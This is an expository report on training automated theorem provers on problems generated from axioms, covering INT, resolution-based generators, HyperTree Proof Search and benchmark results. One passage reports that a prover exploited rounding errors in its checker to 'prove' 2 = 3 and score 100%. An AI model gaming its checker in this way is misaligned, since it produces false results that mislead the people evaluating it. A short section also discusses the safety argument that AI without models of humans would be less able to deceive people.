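# Training theorem provers on synthetic problems generated from axioms

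## Axioms, proofs and what counts as purely synthetic training

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Both statements and proofs are written in a formal language, which is strict enough for another program to check every step. The field has uses in mathematics and in the verification of software and hardware. Since about 2016, researchers have used neural networks to guide the search for a proof. They usually train a network to imitate the steps of proofs written by experts, as *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) describes.

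In axiom-only training, a program called the generator starts from the axioms of a field and produces statements, usually with their proofs. The prover, the program that searches for proofs, learns from this output instead of from experts' theorems and proofs. The only human input is the axioms, the inference rules and the generator's code.

### Formal systems and machine-checked proofs

A formal system consists of a grammar that defines what counts as a statement, a list of axioms (statements accepted without proof), and inference rules for deriving new statements from established ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A theorem is any statement that has a proof.

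Suppose a system has three axioms: A, A→B ("if A, then B") and B→C. Its only rule derives Y from X and X→Y. C is then a theorem, and there are two ways to find that out.

- Forward reasoning starts from the axioms. A and A→B give B, and B and B→C give C.
- Backward reasoning starts from the goal, C. Only B→C ends in C, so a proof of B would be enough. Only A→B ends in B, so a proof of A would be enough. A is an axiom, and the search is over.

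Real systems have the same structure but are larger. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues, 2021) uses ten axiom sets, which range in size from 7 axioms, for group theory, to 108. Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, has a single inference rule, which replaces the variables of a known theorem with new expressions.

Each line of a proof applies a fixed rule, so checking is mechanical. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small trusted program called the kernel does it. The kernel can check that a derivation is valid, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) draws this distinction, and one of its examples comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. A constant in one bound depends on the packing,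 but the intended statement needs a single constant for all packings.

This gap between informal and formal statements is harmless during axiom-only training, because a generated theorem has no informal original to misrepresent. It matters at test time, when someone has to translate human problems into the prover's language.

### Why generating a theorem is easier than proving one

Suppose that ten inferences are available at every point, and that exactly one sequence of five inferences leads to a certain goal. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of that length, so a prover without guidance will try about 50,000 of them, on average, before it finds the right one. A generator can make any five inferences and produce a true statement with its proof. At ten steps, the prover has ten billion sequences to search, while the generator makes only ten inferences. Wang and Deng explain that any new theorem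 will do for the generator, whereas the prover has to prove one that somebody else has specified.

This asymmetry makes the method possible. A program with no skill in proving can generate problems it could never have solved, along with their solutions. The solutions also convert directly into training examples for a prover that works backward from the goal. The forward derivation of C above gives two examples: when the goal is C, use B→C, and when the goal is B, use A→B.

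Not every generator produces a proof with each problem. Minimo, the system presented in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), writes conjectures without proofs and must then search for the proofs like any other prover. Generators that can stop at any statement have a different problem, which is that most of those statements are of no interest to anyone. Firoiu and colleagues give the example of factoring numbers of cryptographic size. Such problems are short, hard and varied, but practice on them would teach a prover little about mathematics.

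### How a network guides the search

A guiding network scores the possible next steps, and the search tries the high-scoring ones first. In the prover of Firoiu and colleagues, the score is the estimated probability that a newly derived formula will appear in the finished proof. Minimo's network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each available step, and a value, which estimates how promising the current state is. Scoring is enough there because the list of available steps is finite. In Lean, a step may require an expression that appears nowhere in the problem, such as a number that satisfies "there exists an x such that ...". OpenAI therefore describes the set of actions in formal mathematics as infinite, and the network has to write steps as well as rank them.

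The simplest way to train such a network is behaviour cloning, which trains it to give high probability to the step that a recorded proof took in each situation. This method needs finished proofs, which a generator supplies in bulk. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the network learns from the outcomes of the prover's own searches. A prover that finds no proofs therefore gives the network almost nothing to learn from. Firoiu and colleagues train their prover on its successful searches and discard the rest.

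Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spreads effort over many possible continuations. Each round walks down the tree of steps tried so far, and in state s it takes the step a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The game-playing program AlphaZero popularized this form, though details vary between provers. Q is the average result of earlier visits through that step, P is the policy's probability for the step, the two Ns count visits to the state and to the step, and c is a constant. Each step gets a bonus proportional to P that shrinks as visits to the step accumulate, so the search gradually relies less on P and more on Q. At the end of the walk, the search adds a new state, obtains a value for it and updates the averages along the path.

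The meaning of a trained prover's score depends on the test problems. Success on generated theorems held back from training shows only that the network has learned the generator's patterns. An out-of-distribution test uses problems from another source or of another shape. In experiments by Firoiu and colleagues, the strongest network solved close to 100% of the generated problems in most domains. On human-written problems that had not been used in generation or training, the best trained prover solved 72%, against 42% for a basic version without learning. This 30-point gain is evidence of transfer from generated problems to human-written ones. The shortfall from 100% is harder to interpret, because the human-written problems may be both less familiar and harder.

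Four collections of human-written problems supply most of the tests in this field:

- TPTP is a public library of logic problems, sorted by axiom set. Firoiu and colleagues took 606 theorems from it, in geometry, field theory, set theory and other areas.
- set.mm is the largest Metamath library. It contains theorems with their proofs, and experimenters set part of it aside for testing.
- IMO-AG-30 consists of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. AlphaGeometry, a prover from Google DeepMind and New York University, solved 25 of them, as Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reported.
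- miniF2F contains olympiad-level problems in the languages of several proof systems. It no longer separates strong provers well: *OProver* (2026) gives a score of 93.3% for an openly available model with 32 attempts per problem.

### Three grades of synthetic data

Many recent provers learn from data described as synthetic. The term covers three practices that differ in how much human mathematics they use.

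The mildest form of synthetic training generates new proofs of statements written by people. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) trained a prover on theorems from a human library but without any human proofs, and it did better than provers that had learned from human proofs alone. AlphaProof, the Lean prover presented in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), also belongs here. Its training set was 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language, according to Nature Asia (2025). *OProver* uses public Lean collections and informal mathematics from the web. The label "tabula rasa" (blank slate) can mislead. Poesia and colleagues apply it to two earlier systems, TacticZero and rlCoP, while noting that both practised on problems that people had written.

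A further step is to recombine human material into new theorems. Wang and Deng's generator, MetaGen, cuts the proofs in set.mm into pieces and joins them into proofs of statements that the library lacks. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) train one model both to pose conjectures and to prove them, imitating how mathematicians pose variants of known results. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a network takes a problem that the prover failed to solve and writes a related, easier one.

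Axiom-only generation uses no human theorems at any stage. Firoiu and colleagues' forward proposer applies random inferences to a set of axioms. INT, a generator of algebra problems, transforms a trivial statement step by step into a less obvious one. AlphaGeometry's generator draws random diagrams and deduces facts about them. Minimo generates conjectures with a network that starts with random weights. This report covers axiom-only training and uses the other two practices for comparison.

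A quick way to classify a system is to ask whether it could still train if every human-written theorem and proof were deleted. AlphaProof would have no problems to prove and MetaGen would have no proofs to cut up, but the forward proposer would run as before. The test must also cover pretraining, because the training data of a language model trained on web text included many human proofs, however its later training problems are generated. Descriptions of training methods often use a weaker standard. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes self-play, in which one model poses problems and another solves them, as requiring no manually annotated data. A system can meet that condition even if it starts from a pretrained language model and a set of human-written problems.

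Training data that passes the deletion test still depends on human judgement, because people choose the axioms and tune the generator. Firoiu and colleagues, for example, chose the length and randomness of their derivations partly by how hard the resulting theorems were for E, a prover that people had engineered over many years. Their data counts as purely synthetic because they did not consult the test problems, but it drew on human expertise through E.

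### Why train without human mathematics

Researchers first turned to synthetic problems because formal proofs written by humans were scarce. Wang and Deng estimate that a graduate student in computer science can take months to master a formal language, and then days to formalise one page of a textbook. In 2021, Firoiu and colleagues put mathlib, Lean's main library, at 22 MB, 25,000 times smaller than the training text for the language model GPT-3. In 2024, Poesia and colleagues cited a collection of about 500 MB from five proof assistants, still tiny beside the terabytes of Python code on GitHub. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), who built AlphaGeometry, write in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that the shortage was worse in geometry because human geometry proofs are unusually hard to translate into a machine-checkable form.

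This motive is now much weaker. Mathlib has 220,675 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, and the *OProver* corpus contains 6.86 million machine-checked proofs of 1.77 million statements. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean proofs OpenAI released for ten new results in August 2026 total 20.6 MB, nearly the size of all of mathlib in 2021. Difficult material is still scarce. About three quarters of the *OProver* statements are at high-school level or below, and fewer than 5% are at graduate level. There is also no existing library for a newly invented axiom system.

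Generators also offer an unlimited supply of problems, which remains a separate reason to use them even as the libraries grow. A program that learns Go can play new games against itself for ever. A prover, as OpenAI observes, has no opponent and needs a set of statements to prove, which a generator can supply without end. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* gives some mathematical support for this approach. If the prover generalises in certain ways and the network of theorems is sufficiently well connected, the set of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of training rounds, even when a simple random walk picks the conjectures. Whether real provers and real mathematics meet these conditions is an empirical question. Wang and Deng also point out that a prover can train on only finitely many of the infinitely many possible theorems, and that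 some are more useful for training than others.

The last motive is control over the prover's training data. Poesia and colleagues note that standard benchmark problems are known facts, often presented informally somewhere in public training data. When a language model solves one, its success may come from reasoning or from memorization. A network trained only on consequences of the axioms cannot have seen the published solution, so its successes are clearer evidence of reasoning.

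This argument also has a safety version. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) considers an AI that learns only from abstract science, engineering and mathematics, reasoning that a system without a model of human behaviour would be far less able to trick people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, add that people could place more trust in their own checks of such a system's work, though they warn that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. But Hubinger notes that a system with no knowledge of people could not help align other AI systems with human purposes.

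## Generating algebra theorems by transforming a trivial statement

INT generates algebra problems by transforming trivial statements such as a = a. It is the oldest of the four axiom-only generators introduced above. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) built it both to supply training problems and to test how well provers perform on theorems unlike those they trained on, so it lets users change one feature of the problems while holding the others fixed.

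### How INT builds a theorem

INT has 18 axioms. Thirteen concern equality, such as a + b = b + a and a · 1 = a. The other five concern inequalities, such as a² ≥ 0. The user supplies some trivial starting statements and an axiom order, a list of axioms to apply in sequence. The generator picks a starting statement at random and works through the list. Each step must produce a statement that follows from the previous one, the listed axiom and any premises the step adds.

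An axiom can act on the current statement through two kinds of rule:

- A transformation rule rewrites one part of the statement. For commutativity of addition, it finds a sum x₁ + x₂ and swaps the two terms.
- An extension rule builds a new statement around the old one. For commutativity, it takes a statement L = R, draws a term n and returns R + n = n + L.

The generator uses an extension rule only when no transformation rule fits. Almost all extension rules make the statement more complicated, and Wu and colleagues wanted compact statements with long proofs. Seven axioms, including all five order axioms, have only an extension rule.

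Their worked example uses four axioms:

| Step | Axiom | Statement after the step | New premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | a = a | none |
| 1 | Associativity of addition | a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c | none |
| 2 | Commutativity of addition | a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c | none |
| 3 | If x = y, then x ≥ y | a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c | none |
| 4 | If x ≥ y and z ≥ w, then x + z ≥ y + w | (a + (b + c)) + d ≥ ((b + a) + c) + e | d ≥ e |

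Step 1 needs an extension rule, because a = a contains no sum to regroup. The generator draws b and c and adds them to both sides with different brackets. Step 2 applies a transformation that swaps a and b. Step 3 replaces the equality with a weaker inequality. Step 4 adds d on the left and e on the right, which is valid only if d is at least as large as e, so the generator records d ≥ e as a premise. The final theorem is that a + (b + c) + d ≥ b + a + c + e, given d ≥ e.

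The record gives four training examples for a prover that works backward, if it is read from the bottom up. In the first example, the goal is the finished theorem and the correct step is to apply the last axiom. Since d ≥ e is given, this leaves only a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c to prove.

Anyone who copies this design should check for missing premises. The division axiom, which gives 1 = a · (1/b) when a = b, requires a to be nonzero, but the published extension rule adds no such premise. One of the sample theorems, 1 = (1/((1/(b + 0)) · b)) · 1, has no premises, though it holds only if b is nonzero.

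### Controlling the length of proofs

A simpler program could choose axioms and terms at random and collect the true statements that result. Wu and colleagues warn that theorems made this way often have short proofs. A random step tends to yield something like b + c = c + b, which takes one axiom to prove and is unrelated to the previous step. Steps can also cancel each other, as when swapping two terms twice restores the original sum.

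INT deals with the first problem by making every step act on the result of the previous step, so the recorded proof uses the whole axiom order. The second problem can still occur. For example, if the order lists commutativity twice in a row, the generator may swap a sum and then swap it back. The length of the axiom order is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

Two numbers describe each set of problems: L, the length of the axiom order, and K, the number of distinct axioms in it. Raising L lengthens the chain of steps. The example above has K = 4 and L = 4. The order [B, B, A, C] has L = 4 but K = 3, because axiom B occurs twice.

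Some axioms still appear far more often than others. In a sample of 10,000 theorems, the axiom that turns an equality into an inequality made up 10.2% of all steps, because nearly every problem requires that change. An axiom that moves a term across an inequality made up 1.1%, because it applies only when the left side is a sum.

### Six tests of generalisation

For each setting, Wu and colleagues set aside 1,000 test problems and trained networks by behaviour cloning on 1.5 million others. They compared two main kinds of network. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, takes the problem as text and outputs the next step as text. A graph network takes each formula as a diagram of terms and operations, then selects an axiom and the terms to apply it to.

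When training and test problems came from the same settings, success rates on the two never differed by more than 2 percentage points. Transformers' success rate on the test problems was 15.3 points higher than that of graph networks. The other five tests changed something between training and testing.

One test made the terms more complex. A prover that can expand (a + b)² should also be able to expand (a + (b + c))², which takes the same axioms and the same number of steps. Transformers trained on starting statements with single variables lost 25.6 points on average when the starting terms contained one arithmetic operation, and 31.5 points when they contained two. Graph networks lost at most 3 points.

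Another pair of tests restricted the variety of the training problems. In one, the networks trained on a limited number of axiom orders and faced 1,000 orders they had never seen. In the other, the restriction applied to axiom combinations, which are the sets of axioms used regardless of order. The averages over several values of K and L were:

| Variety in training | Transformer, training | Transformer, unseen | Graph network, training | Graph network, unseen |
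|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 orders | 93.2% | 10.0% | 87.6% | 21.1% |
| 500 orders | 93.4% | 62.8% | 86.6% | 53.6% |
| 2,000 orders | 93.6% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| 5,000 orders | 93.7% | 91.8% | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| 25 combinations | 96.1% | 29.3% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 combinations | 94.4% | 91.3% | 72.8% | 71.9% |

This is the most useful result for anyone building a generator. With 100 orders, the network trained on about 15,000 problems per order and had a training score of 93.2%, but it solved only a tenth of the problems with new orders. Adding more kinds of problem helped, while adding more problems of the same kinds probably would not have.

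Transformers solved most problems with unseen axiom orders after training on a small fraction of the possible orders. There are about 144 million seven-step orders that use five of the 18 axioms, although the generator cannot carry out all of them. On problems of this type with unseen orders, transformers solved 1.8% after training on 100 orders and 84.0% after training on 5,000.

Graph networks did better than transformers when there was little variety and worse when there was a lot. Wu and colleagues suggest that transformers had larger gaps because they write free text and may write an invalid step, while a graph network can only choose terms that exist in the problem.

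The fifth test fixed L at 7 and varied K. Both kinds of network generally did best on the K they had trained on, and got worse as K moved away from it in either direction.

The last test held K at 3 and changed the length of the proofs. These are averages over five training runs:

| Network and training length | Tested on 3 steps | Tested on 5 steps | Tested on 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 steps | 97.6% | 31.5% | 10.9% |
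| Transformer, 5 steps | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| Transformer, 7 steps | 96.6% | 87.0% | 75.1% |
| Graph network, 3 steps | 91.5% | 45.6% | 16.5% |
| Graph network, 5 steps | 86.4% | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Graph network, 7 steps | 82.0% | 71.4% | 56.5% |

Such provers generally do worse on proofs longer than those in training, and here their performance drops steeply. Training on longer proofs helped, but it lowered scores on shorter ones. When trained on seven-step problems, transformers lost only one point on three-step problems, while graph networks lost more than nine.

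### Adding search

All these scores come from networks that choose each step without looking ahead. Wu and colleagues then added Monte Carlo tree search to the graph networks. A full search was impractical because a state can have about 1.3 million possible steps: 18 axioms, each with up to three arguments drawn from as many as 42 terms. They searched only over the choice of axiom and let the trained network fill in the arguments. A second network, trained on 1,000 of the first network's proof attempts, estimated the value of each state.

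A network trained on three-step proofs solved 25% of seven-step problems without search and 40% with it. The 25% figure is uncertain, since graph networks averaged only 16.5% on the same kind of test in the five-run experiment. Search helped the network trained on seven-step proofs most, raising its average success over the three lengths from 69% to 90%. Without search, this network did worse than one trained on five-step proofs, which scored 78%, so comparing the networks without search would have led to the wrong choice of training data.

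Search of this kind needs a fast checker because it tries many steps that don't lead to a proof. INT's proof assistant took 1.28 milliseconds per step, compared with 7.96 milliseconds for HOL Light, an established proof assistant.

None of the six tests contains a human-written problem. Many INT theorems are simplification exercises, such as 1 · (b + a) = (0 + (a + b)) + 0. Wu and colleagues say that a hand-coded program might do well on them but be useless elsewhere, and they recommend using INT alongside collections of real mathematics. Researchers soon tried similar generated algebra on human-written problems in three main experiments.

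### Generated algebra in a Metamath prover

The first experiment used GPT-f, a Metamath prover that Polu and Sutskever (2020) built from a language model in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. They trained it on the human proofs in set.mm and some generated ones. GPT-f completed 2.3% more Metamath proofs when synthetic theorems made up 1% of the training data, which Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that INT is useful in real mathematics.

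The original experiment supports a weaker claim. Only 100 of the 400 added proofs came from a generator modelled on INT, and the other 300 were calculations with nine-digit numbers. The INT-style proofs made up about an eighth of the added proof steps. Polu and Sutskever did not test the two kinds separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from INT-style algebra.

The gain also depended on the network:

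| Network | Without synthetic proofs | With synthetic proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, no pretraining | 29.22% | 28.96% |
| 160 million parameters, pretrained | 34.12% | 34.79% |
| 700 million parameters, pretrained | 40.28% | 42.56% |

The 2.3% figure is the difference in the last row, or about 23 of roughly 1,000 held-out theorems. The smaller pretrained network gained less than a point, and the one without pretraining lost a little, within the normal variation between runs. Raising the synthetic share to 5% lowered performance at the sizes tested. The networks that improved had been pretrained on web text and mathematical papers, so the experiment provides no evidence for training on axioms alone.

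Polu and Sutskever added this data because Metamath has no equivalent of Lean's ring command, which proves routine algebraic equalities in one step, and set.mm contains few exercises of this kind. After training on the generated proofs, the larger network proved 82% of new equalities from the same generator, up from 7%. If the improvement on human theorems came from handling such routine subgoals, the same data should be less useful to a prover that can call ring.

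### A curriculum of composed inequalities

Two years later, Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI used generated inequalities to study whether a prover can learn on its own to solve hard problems by starting with easy ones. For *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), they wrote a generator for Lean in the spirit of INT. It builds expressions whose signs it can track, inserts them into well-known inequalities, such as the one between arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM) or the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and then combines the results by operations such as addition or multiplication. Because this generator starts from named human theorems, it fails the deletion test for axiom-only training.

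Two settings control the difficulty. N_D, which ranges from 0 to 6, is the number of times the generator composes inequalities. N_S, which ranges from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the inserted expressions are. The team generated 100 statements for each of the 56 pairs of values, or 5,600 in total. They gave the prover no proofs of these statements, but did give it proofs of 100 separate, easy statements with N_D = 1.

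The prover learned by expert iteration, in which it repeatedly attempted every statement and the team retrained the network on the successful proofs. A control version kept attempting the same statements without retraining. Of the 800 problems at depth N_D = 6, expert iteration solved six and the control solved none. This is evidence that the prover progressed slightly beyond the level of its examples.

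Polu and colleagues added the 5,600 inequalities and 327 human-written exercises to a training collection from mathlib, then tested the model on competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test set, compared with 35.2% for expert iteration on mathlib alone, a difference of about three problems out of 244. Both sets were added at once, so their effects can't be separated, and the human-written exercises were much more similar to the test problems.

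### From random identities to textbook identities

The clearest test of transfer came from Meta AI's *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced Equations, a small proving environment with 219 rules for manipulating real-valued expressions. Equations has no library of human proofs, so a generator produced all the proofs for the initial training.

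They describe two ways of generating theorems. One, a random walk, closely resembles INT. It starts from a random expression A₀ and applies random rules to get equivalent expressions A₁, A₂, …, A_N. The theorem is A₀ = A_N, and the sequence of rules is its proof. To stop the rules with the fewest conditions from dominating, the generator samples rarely used rules more often. The resulting theorems were very easy to prove.

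The second method builds a network of facts, starting from random hypotheses and repeatedly applying rules to facts already in the network to add new ones. For example, if the network contains A ≤ B and B ≤ C, the method can add A ≤ C. This produces more varied theorems than the random walk, because a proof can combine several earlier facts instead of only rewriting a single expression. Lample and colleagues used this method to generate their training data.

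The test set, called Identities, contained 160 facts of the kind found in mathematics books, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x). The network soon solved every generated problem, but it never solved more than 36% of Identities, however many attempts it made.

The 36% figure measures transfer, but it still partly reflects human mathematics because the team pretrained its models on 40 GB of mathematical papers. The higher figure, 91.3%, came from further training on the 160 identities themselves. The network received the statements without proofs, searched for proofs, learned from its successes and tried again. The score counts every identity it solved at least once during this process. It shows that a network trained on random theorems can be a good starting point for learning on human problems, but it doesn't measure how many the network could solve without that further training.

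The identities were hard partly because the rules were so elementary. Even (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps. The network had no rule for sin(2π) = 0 or cos²(x) + sin²(x) = 1, and its first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, though it later found one that took 69. Shorter proofs were much better training data. In a smaller experiment, the success rate on Identities reached 78.1% when the network learned from only the shortest proof of each solved goal, compared with 40.6% when it learned from all the proofs.

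Lample and colleagues also found that their network exploited errors in the checker. An early version of Equations evaluated constant expressions approximately, and the network "proved" that 2 = 3 by applying the exponential function to both sides until both results were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. With that version, it could prove any statement and scored 100%. The team fixed the problem by allowing automatic evaluation only for rational numbers, where it is exact. A prover that learns from its own successes will also learn from false proofs, so a perfect score is a reason to inspect the checker.

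The team also translated generated theorems into Lean and mixed them into the training data of a separate prover. Without them, the prover's score on the miniF2F test set fell from 41.0% to 38.5%, or by about six problems. This comparison isolates the effect of the generated data, which the two OpenAI experiments do not do for algebra. However, this generator took its rules from 1,702 mathlib theorems, so its input included human mathematics.

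### Later work on inequalities

INT's problems are far easier than olympiad problems. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) introduces AIPS, a system meant to close that gap. AIPS starts from symmetric expressions in a few variables and applies classical inequalities to them. It generated 191,643 theorems in eight hours on 32 processors.

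AIPS drops the assumption that a longer derivation makes a harder problem. Each inequality in a chain can lose some precision, and after enough steps the two sides may be so far apart that a crude argument is enough to prove the result. AIPS therefore limits the number of steps and keeps a new inequality only if the two sides can still be equal, for instance when a = b = c. Wei and colleagues observe that solutions to hard olympiad inequalities usually use only two or three classical results. One of the generated theorems became a problem in a major city's 2024 olympiad.

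AIPS uses a network to judge which subgoal looks easiest. The team trained this network on generated problems, from easiest to hardest, and AIPS solved 10 of 20 inequalities at International Mathematical Olympiad level. It needed no human proofs, but its engine contains human theorems such as AM–GM, Jensen's inequality and Schur's inequality. Its success therefore supports training on generated problems, but not training from axioms alone.

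More recent systems rely on language models and specialised algebra software. *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) is an early example. In *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes intermediate lemmas, and algebra programs find exact certificates for them, for instance by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Lean then checks the complete proof. Beyond competition problems, IneqAgent has proved strengthened forms of Dittert's conjecture, a statement about matrices, in dimensions four and five.

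## Generating first-order theorems by random inference

INT needs hand-written rules for each of its axioms, so anyone who wants problems in geometry or set theory has to write new rules. In *Learning To Prove From Synthetic Theorems* (2020), Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues built a generator with no rules for any particular field. It randomly combines axioms written in first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and the relations between them, using a general inference rule called resolution. Their prover uses the same rule to search for proofs.

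### Resolution and refutation

Resolution works on clauses, which join literals with "or" (∨). A literal is a basic statement or its negation (¬). Clauses have been the most widely used notation in automated reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning*. The statement "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" becomes the clause ¬parent(X, Y) ∨ ¬parent(Y, Z) ∨ grandparent(X, Z), which holds for all X, Y and Z.

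Resolution derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Either A or ¬A is false, so the rest of the clause containing it must be true. Literals with variables only need to match after some substitution. For example, parent(X, Y) matches parent(alice, bob) when X is alice and Y is bob.

Provers normally use resolution to find a contradiction. They add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and try to derive the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. The refutation below proves that alice is charlie's grandparent. It adapts an example from *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021).

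| No. | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬parent(X, Y) ∨ ¬parent(Y, Z) ∨ grandparent(X, Z) | Axiom |
| 2 | parent(alice, bob) | Axiom |
| 3 | parent(bob, charlie) | Axiom |
| 4 | ¬grandparent(alice, charlie) | Negated conjecture |
| 5 | ¬parent(alice, Y) ∨ ¬parent(Y, charlie) | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬parent(bob, charlie) | 5 and 2 |
| 7 | Empty clause | 6 and 3 |

Factoring, the companion rule to resolution, merges two literals of one clause when a substitution makes them identical. Together the two rules are complete for refutation, meaning that if the conjecture follows from the axioms, some sequence of steps reaches the empty clause. Finding that sequence is hard because the number of available inferences can grow with the square of the number of clauses.

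### Saturation

Saturation is the usual way to organise the search. The prover keeps a set of processed clauses and a queue of candidates. In each round it takes the candidate with the lowest score, combines it with every processed clause and adds the results to the queue. It also discards clauses that are special cases of others. Occasionally it takes the oldest candidate instead of the lowest-scoring one, so that no clause stays in the queue forever. If the queue becomes empty, the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

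A prover's performance depends heavily on its cost function. Leading provers such as E and Vampire choose among many cost functions that experts have tuned. Aygün and colleagues wrote their own bare prover so that none of this expertise would affect the results, and used clause size as a very crude cost. The size of a clause is the number of nodes it has when drawn as a tree, so clause 2 has size 5 (one node each for the clause, the literal and the formula, and two for the names).

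In the family example, size does not distinguish useful new clauses from dead ends. A prover that goes by size alone processes the three short clauses first and then clause 1, which produces six new clauses, all of size 9. Three of them, including clause 5, lead to the empty clause in two more steps. The others are dead ends, such as ¬parent(X, alice) ∨ grandparent(X, bob), which is useless here because the axioms mention no parent of alice. A better cost function would put the three useful clauses first, and Aygün and colleagues trained networks to do this.

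### The forward proposer

The forward proposer generates a theorem by starting from the axioms and picking one of the available resolution steps uniformly at random. Every later step must use the clause just derived. After ten steps it stops, and the theorem is that the axioms imply the last clause.

On the family axioms, the proposer might resolve clauses 1 and 2 to get ¬parent(bob, Z) ∨ grandparent(alice, Z), meaning that any child of bob is a grandchild of alice. Resolving this with clause 3 gives grandparent(alice, charlie), the theorem proved above. If the proposer had instead matched clause 2 with the other parent literal in clause 1, it would have derived the dead-end clause, which says that any parent of alice is a grandparent of bob. Both derived clauses are true, and the proposer has no criterion for choosing between them.

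The restriction to the latest clause, known as linear resolution, serves to give the final theorem a deep derivation, as does INT's rule that every step must act on the previous statement. Linear resolution can in principle refute whatever full resolution can. A separate limitation is that the proposer cannot produce theorems whose conclusion does not fit into a single clause, which make up about a fifth of the human-written test problems.

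Aygün and colleagues took ten axiom sets from TPTP, leaving out any that required equality, which their prover did not support. For each set they generated 25,000 theorems for training and 1,000 for validation.

### From proofs to a cost function

The training data comes from new proof searches, not from the derivations the proposer already has for every theorem. The basic prover, with clause size as its cost function, tries to prove each theorem from scratch. After every success, the program labels each clause from that search positive if it appears in the proof and negative if it does not. It then discards most of the negatives to leave equal numbers of both.

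A derivation contains only needed steps, while the basic prover's search also produces useless clauses, and the network needs examples of both to learn to tell them apart. But a theorem that the basic prover fails to prove contributes no training data, so the training set leaves out the hardest generated theorems.

The negative labels are also unreliable. In the family example, ¬parent(bob, Z) ∨ grandparent(alice, Z) begins a refutation as short as the one in the table, but the clause gets a negative label if the prover finishes through clause 5 instead. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that a negative example may belong to another proof, but argue that such labels still help by giving more weight to the clauses that did work.

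The trained network estimates the probability p that a clause will appear in the proof. The prover then uses the cost

(1 − p) + w/M,

where w is the clause's size and M is a constant. Aygün and colleagues found that 1 − p alone was generally not enough, because the network learns which clauses belong in a proof but not when to derive them. They set M to 16 after trials on part of GEO8, one of the geometry sets. They describe the size term as a small addition, but it has considerable influence at this setting. A clause of size 25 that the network is certain about costs 0 + 25/16 ≈ 1.56, the same as a clause of size 9 that the network rules out completely (1 + 9/16).

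They trained two kinds of network, separately for each axiom set. The small network is a plain five-layer network whose input is 38 numbers, mostly counts of the literals, variables and distinct predicates in the clause, and similar totals for the starting clauses. The input doesn't show which symbols occur where. In the family example, the useful clause about bob's children and the useless one about alice's parents have identical counts, so the small network would have to give them the same score. The graph network receives the full structure of the clause and the starting clauses, so it can in principle tell the two apart.

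### Results on human-written problems

The test set was 606 TPTP theorems, with five minutes for each. In this table, "E" is the prover without its special options, and "E, auto" is E with its heuristics turned on.

| Field | Theorems | Basic prover | Small network | Graph network | E | E, auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (2 sets) | 183 | 15 | 43 | 47 | 84 | 125 |
| Geometry (4 sets) | 331 | 222 | 252 | 220 | 219 | 331 |
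| Group theory | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Knowledge representation | 41 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 38 |
| Number theory | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Set theory | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 606 | 255 | 326 | 296 | 329 | 529 |

The comparison with the basic prover is the cleanest evidence of transfer, because the provers differ only in their cost function. With the small network, trained only on random consequences of the axioms, the prover solved 71 more problems than the basic prover, or 54% instead of 42%. But results did not improve in number theory or set theory, and in geometry the graph network solved two fewer problems than the basic prover.

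Plain E did about as well as the small network, and its narrow overall lead came from field theory, where it solved almost twice as many problems. Aygün and colleagues report that the learned cost functions did better than plain E on eight of the ten axiom sets, but two of those eight are ties. They acknowledge that E with its heuristics was far ahead of everything else.

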